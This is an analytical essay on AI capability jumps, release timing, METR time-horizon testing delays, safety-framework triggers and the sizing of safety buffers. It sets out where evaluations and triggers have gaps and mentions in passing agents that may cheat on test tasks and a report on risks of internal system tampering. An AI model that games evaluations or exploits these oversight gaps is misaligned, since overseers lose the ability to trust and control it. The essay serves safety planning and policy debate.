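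Most of the unnamed updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are less important for agents, since they mainly change the tone and style of answers. But some changes can weaken a model. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because users preferred faster answers. It also cut the "Extended" setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT during those weeks, then tested its successor after the March release, could have overestimated the improvement.

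### How a change in secrecy can look like a jump

Developers test checkpoints throughout training, so they can watch an ability improve over weeks or months before the public sees the change all at once. For example, OpenAI's staff had checkpoints from GPT-4's training run, but outsiders saw nothing between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the finished model.

If a company always waits the same length of time before releasing a model, the public trend lags behind the internal one but keeps the same shape. If the wait changes, the public trend can jump even when internal progress is steady. Suppose a company's best internal model gains one point a month, and the company releases models when they are six months old. The public trend also rises by one point a month, six points below the internal one. If the company then releases a brand-new model, the public frontier rises six points above its trend. By the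 usual calculation, this is a six-month jump, although the pace of progress inside the company did not change.

While the wait is shrinking, progress looks faster than it is. If the wait falls from seven months to two over two years, the public sees 29 months of progress in 24 months, or about 1.2 times the true pace. This apparent speedup ends once the wait stops shrinking. An effect of this size could explain only a small part of the acceleration since 2024, because horizons on METR's original tasks grew 1.8 times as fast from 2024 as they had since 2019.

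AI companies' own staff don't always see steady growth either, and Redwood Research notes that their models' abilities have sometimes surprised them. Release timing probably didn't create the recent acceleration at Anthropic, because METR's estimate of the acceleration rose when it included unreleased models. Other developers have published too little about their unreleased models for anyone to make the same comparison.

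## How should safety planning allow for jumps and fast releases?

The leading AI companies now release a new model about every two months, and the abilities of a few models have been months ahead of the trend. Testers have to assess each model before the next one replaces it, and developers need safeguards ready before an agent becomes dangerous. Both jobs take time, so testers and developers need early warning.

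### How long testing takes

A METR time-horizon evaluation involves roughly 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice, METR needs at least one to two weeks because its staff have to set up access, learn how the model behaves, and fix problems with the testing software and tasks. Several people also review every run in which the agent may have cheated.

Publication often takes longer still. The table compares release dates with the dates on which METR added each model to its public chart.

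| Model | Released or announced | On METR's chart | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
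| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

An evaluation takes at least a week, so METR must have had access to o3 and Sonnet 4.5 before the public did. Without early access, a result can be nearly out of date when it is published. METR published GPT-5.4's time horizon 13 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the chart still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 in the summer.

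Measurements above 16 hours were also unreliable on the older tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between 8 and 20 hours is nearly five months of progress. One task could therefore hide a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, or make one appear where there was none.

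Longer tasks would help, but testing them on people is slow. Each attempt at a 160-hour task takes four weeks of full-time work, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs to do it. Money is a smaller problem. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt would cost at least $8,000. Testing 30 such tasks on four people each, the usual number, would cost about $1 million, which an AI company could easily afford.

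### What outside testers can and cannot conclude

Testers have often had less time with a model than they wanted. The *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers were getting less than a week with OpenAI's o3, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. Anthropic has recently been more consistent, giving METR ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and, three weeks later, another ten with Claude Opus 5.5. A time-horizon evaluation takes about that long when little goes wrong, so METR used a handful of tasks instead of running one.

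Information from the developer can partly make up for a lack of testing time. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the test results might be misleading. The answers made METR more confident in the results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). After testing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR wrote that a better assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information. For Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee. It based its assessment mainly on this information and used its own tests as a supplement. This is a sensible use of ten days, but it makes the conclusions depend on whether Anthropic's information is complete and accurate.

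METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. Its observations date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. Anthropic released the finished model 47 days later, on 9 November. Mythos Preview had improved noticeably between checkpoints, so METR's result may not hold for the released version of Mythos 5.2. METR worked without payment and wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

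A short test is especially poor at showing how a model changes the company that uses it. In its work on Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Access to the model helps answer the first question but hardly helps with the second, for which METR needed its eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. It finished that investigation after making its observations on Mythos 5.2. METR also said the Opus 5.5 tests were not meant to check whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policy.

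Thorough reviews take time. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At the latest pace, time horizons double in about that long. A warning this late is useful for correcting the rules but of little use for the models it describes.

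### When the rules require new tests

A release, a date, an increase in computing power or a measured ability can trigger safety tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has used all four triggers at different times. The 2023 version required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. In 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite that replaced this system with one centred on regular Risk Reports. If the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also explain how the new model changes the analysis.

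OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar voluntary frameworks. Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act, while California's SB 53 sets rules for large developers directly.

| Rule | When the developer assesses a model | What the timing depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Compute and date |
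| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | In regular Risk Reports, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | Date, release and ability |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Before releasing a frontier model, and when an update or an internal agent brings an unusually large gain | Release and ability |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 | After a sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning | Compute and date |
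| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Before putting a model on the market, at chosen points during development, and every six months for its most capable models | Release, date, and compute or stage of training |
| California's SB 53 | When it releases a new or substantially changed model, with summaries of risks from internal use about every three months | Release and date |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The reporting deadline applies only after an incident, so it can speed up the response to a dangerous jump but gives no warning of one.

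Each kind of trigger has gaps, and a release trigger can miss models that only the company's staff use. In August 2026, Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff were already using the stronger one heavily. California's summaries of internal risks and Anthropic's Risk Reports, which include unreleased models, fill part of this gap.

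A date trigger catches gradual progress whatever its source, but a jump can happen the day after a test. A compute trigger prompts tests sooner when compute grows faster. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes six months, and if it grows 64-fold, four months. A compute trigger would also catch a model that is ahead of trend because of an unusually large training run, which is the most plausible explanation for Mythos Preview. But it can miss gains from a better scaffold or a larger token budget, since neither requires new training.

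A trigger based on ability is the most direct kind, but it works only if each new model is compared with the right earlier one. Suppose a company must run full tests whenever a new model's time horizon is at least twice the previous model's. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year and the company releases a model every two months, each model's horizon is only about 1.5 times the last one's, so the company never has to run the tests. If it compared each new model with the last *fully tested* one, the second release would require full tests, because 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. Anthropic's rule takes this better form and compares new models with those in the last Risk Report.

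Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic gathers data on each model and then judges by feel, without a set number, whether it has crossed a line. Graders estimated that reproducing one set of biology reports without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that this didn't cross the next biological threshold but asks what number would have. In this view, each small increase will look acceptable until a model makes a large jump, which the method may not detect in advance.

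Nearly all these frameworks link safeguards to ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. The EU code and California's law leave developers to define which risk levels matter. The law can therefore make a company follow a threshold that the company largely set itself.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

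Anthropic's policy has treated faster AI progress as a danger in itself since March 2025, when the company split its threshold for AI research into two levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross the current threshold. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI could cause a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which means twice both the pace the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

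The policy defines doubling the pace of progress by results, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, doubling the pace would mean growing 81-fold in one year instead of two.

A single jump shouldn't count as twice the pace, because the comparison is with progress sustained over at least three model generations. But the policy excerpted in this definition's footnote doesn't define the length of a generation. If only whole version numbers count, three generations take about three years. If every main release counts, three generations of Anthropic's models take under six months, and a short run of good releases could set a high baseline that would be hard to double later.

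People who have read the same evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend. It attributed the gain to causes other than AI-accelerated research, but was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. By November, according to Cotra, the company was warning in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Mowshowitz also objects to the company's decision not to declare the threshold crossed. Since METR's range of plausible speed-ups runs from 1.3 to 3 times, a threshold of exactly twice the pace was bound to be disputed. A trigger at 1.5 times would have started the preparations sooner and reduced the disagreement.

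### How wide a safety buffer has to be

A safety buffer is the gap between the level of ability at which a developer starts to act and the level at which serious harm becomes possible. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework explicitly includes a buffer, with an alert threshold intended to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company may test more often if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

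If time horizons grow exponentially, the width of the buffer follows from the time it has to cover:

trigger ÷ dangerous level = 2^(−months to cover ÷ doubling time)

If safeguards take three months to build and horizons double every 3.6 months, the trigger for starting work on them must be set at 56% of the dangerous level (2^(−3 ÷ 3.6)). Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. If that much progress can arrive at once, the buffer has to cover eight months, and the trigger falls to 21%.

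If an agent became dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, or a working month, the trigger would be 90 hours with no allowance for a jump and 34 hours with one. GPT-6 Astra, with a reported horizon of about 40 hours, would already have passed the 34-hour trigger but not the 90-hour one.

This calculation assumes that:

- the danger depends on the time horizon, and the developer knows the dangerous level;
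- the developer measures the horizon continuously and without error;
- work on the safeguards starts as soon as an agent reaches the trigger, and takes as long as planned;
- at most one jump happens before the safeguards are ready.

None of these is quite true, and correcting them usually widens the buffer. The table adds the time between tests and uses a longer lead time, taken from a real safeguard.

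| What the buffer covers | Months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that take 3 months | 3 | 56% |
| The same, with a 5-month jump | 8 | 21% |
| The same, with 2 months between tests and 2 weeks of testing | 10.5 | 13% |
| A safeguard that takes 7.5 months | 7.5 | 24% |
| The same, with a 5-month jump | 12.5 | 9% |

The longer lead time is for an automated system that Anthropic built to find ways around its protections against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set this goal on 19 February 2026 and met it on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic had described the goal as a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict, so a developer that needs a safeguard by a certain date can't count on finishing early.

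The right buffer also differs between skills. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview's cyber skills jumped seven months ahead. To allow for a jump of that size, plus three months for safeguards, a developer would have to set the trigger at 15% of the dangerous level, assuming the same doubling time. For a 13-month jump, the top of Epoch's range, the trigger would be 5%. A warning at 5% would come more than a year before a danger that might never arise, and would give the developer very little information. Buffers can protect against moderate jumps, but developers need other defences against the largest ones.

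### Planning for a smooth trend

METR has used a smooth trend for planning. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR estimated how far abilities might advance in the next six months at the recent pace. If that level seemed safe, the assessment could cover models that didn't exist yet. METR had found that agents improve "somewhat smoothly", and it said its projection assumed no surprising algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute.

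With a projection of future capabilities, one careful assessment can cover several releases. If a new model comes out every two months, a six-month projection covers about three, so testers have time to do better work on each assessment. This approach also avoids the expense of protecting against jumps that may never come.

Such a plan can fail even without a jump if it assumes an outdated pace. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon should grow 1.8-fold in six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows that much in about three. A jump equal to five months of progress is worse, because a single release uses up five of the six months.

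The failure is also abrupt. If a company has set its trigger at 56% of the dangerous level and its best agent is just below that, a model five months ahead of trend would have 2.6 times that agent's horizon, or nearly 150% of the dangerous level. It would arrive before the company had begun its three months of work on safeguards. The company could still prevent much of the harm by keeping the model to itself, but it would face commercial pressure to release it, and a thief or the company's own staff might misuse it in the meantime.

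### Planning for jumps

The basic downside of allowing for a five-month jump is that a company starts work on its safeguards five months earlier, however long they take to prepare. If no jump comes, the safeguards are ready five months before anyone needs them.

Whether the wider buffer is worthwhile depends on how often jumps happen. About 15 reasoning models set records on Epoch's index between September 2024 and November 2026, and only Claude Fable 5.2 was around five months ahead of trend. That is about one record every seven weeks, or two every three months. If each record has a one-in-15 chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one jump in three months is 1 − (14 ÷ 15)², or about one in eight. On these figures, the wider buffer is worthwhile if lacking safeguards when a jump happens would be more than eight times as bad as having them ready early.

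One jump in 15 is very weak evidence, and a change in Epoch's method may explain part of that jump. But the index averages over many skills, and jumps in a single dangerous skill are probably more common. A ratio of eight to one seems easy to reach for an agent that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not for one that might fill in expense claims wrongly, where planning for a smooth trend is good enough.

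Planning for jumps can fail too. A jump may be larger than the plan allows for, or come in a skill that nobody was testing. Early warnings may also come so often that staff stop taking them seriously.

### Measures that work in either case

Some precautions are worthwhile whether progress is smooth or not. For example, by testing checkpoints during training, a developer can spot a jump weeks before the model is finished. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Early signs suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before staff could use it widely.

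Testing before internal use matters because a company's own systems are the first a new agent can damage. Twenty-four hours is short, and Anthropic found problems in its safety processes after staff had started using the model. Still, the practice seems to have lasted. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on reviews before internal deployment and lists among its limitations that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

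Developers can also build safeguards before they know which model will need them. For example, the automated system for testing protections against biological weapons is useful for every later Claude model. A company that has already built and tested its safeguards might cut the lead time from three months to two weeks. The trigger in the buffer formula would then rise from 56% to 91% on a smooth trend, and from 21% to 35% with a five-month jump. Almost all of the remaining gap between 35% and 100% comes from the jump itself, which preparation can't remove.

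A limited release, like that of Mythos Preview, gives people more time to respond after a jump has happened. Anthropic states that its scaling policy did not require it to limit that release, so the company's most visible precaution of the year was a matter of judgement. That worked here, but a rule would have given outsiders more assurance that the next company in this position would do the same.

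Outside testers who work inside a company permanently would also reduce the delays, since they wouldn't have to start from nothing with each model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such "embedded evaluators" in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reports that Anthropic has begun working with them, and he wants a law to require them. Their access would be closer to METR's during its eleven-week investigation than to ten days with a model. They would still need the right to publish what they find, which METR had only in part.

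### Objections to wide buffers

The most common complaint about wide buffers is that they cause false alarms. With a trigger at 21% of the dangerous level, a company on a smooth trend gets its warning eight months early, and if its estimate of the dangerous level is too low, the alarm is wrong. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Customers have complained that models refuse too readily, and filters can stop security researchers from using a model to study an attack.

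How much a false alarm matters depends largely on what the alarm triggers. If the company only starts to build and test safeguards, a false alarm uses money and staff time, but customers notice nothing. The company can switch the safeguards on later, when tests show that a model is closer to the dangerous level. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. Because the protections were ready, it could do so without delaying the model's release.

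A more serious objection is that a cautious developer that waits may lose its lead to a careless one and leave the world no safer. Anthropic gives this as a reason for separating what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. This is a strong objection to a company pausing alone, but a much weaker one to preparing early, which needn't delay any release. Every company in a race can make the same argument, which is a good reason for governments to set minimum requirements.

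Another response is to slow progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei's November essay also proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. Slower growth helps when progress is smooth. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 7.2, the trigger for a safeguard that takes three months to put in place could rise from 56% to 75% of the dangerous level.

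It helps much less with jumps. If a single model could still bring the same 2.6-fold leap, the trigger would rise only from 21% to 29%. To protect against jumps, a speed limit would have to restrict both the average pace over a year and how far one model can go beyond the last one that outsiders have fully tested. A developer could comply by training a large model in stages and stopping for tests at each stage.

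Critics also doubt that the companies should decide the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed a slowdown. A slowdown designed by the leading company could protect its lead. Buffers involve the same conflict of interest, because the company that pays for an early warning usually also decides when the warning has come. Anthropic lists five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the models change so quickly, but a buffer protects no one if the developer can move the threshold as its models approach it.
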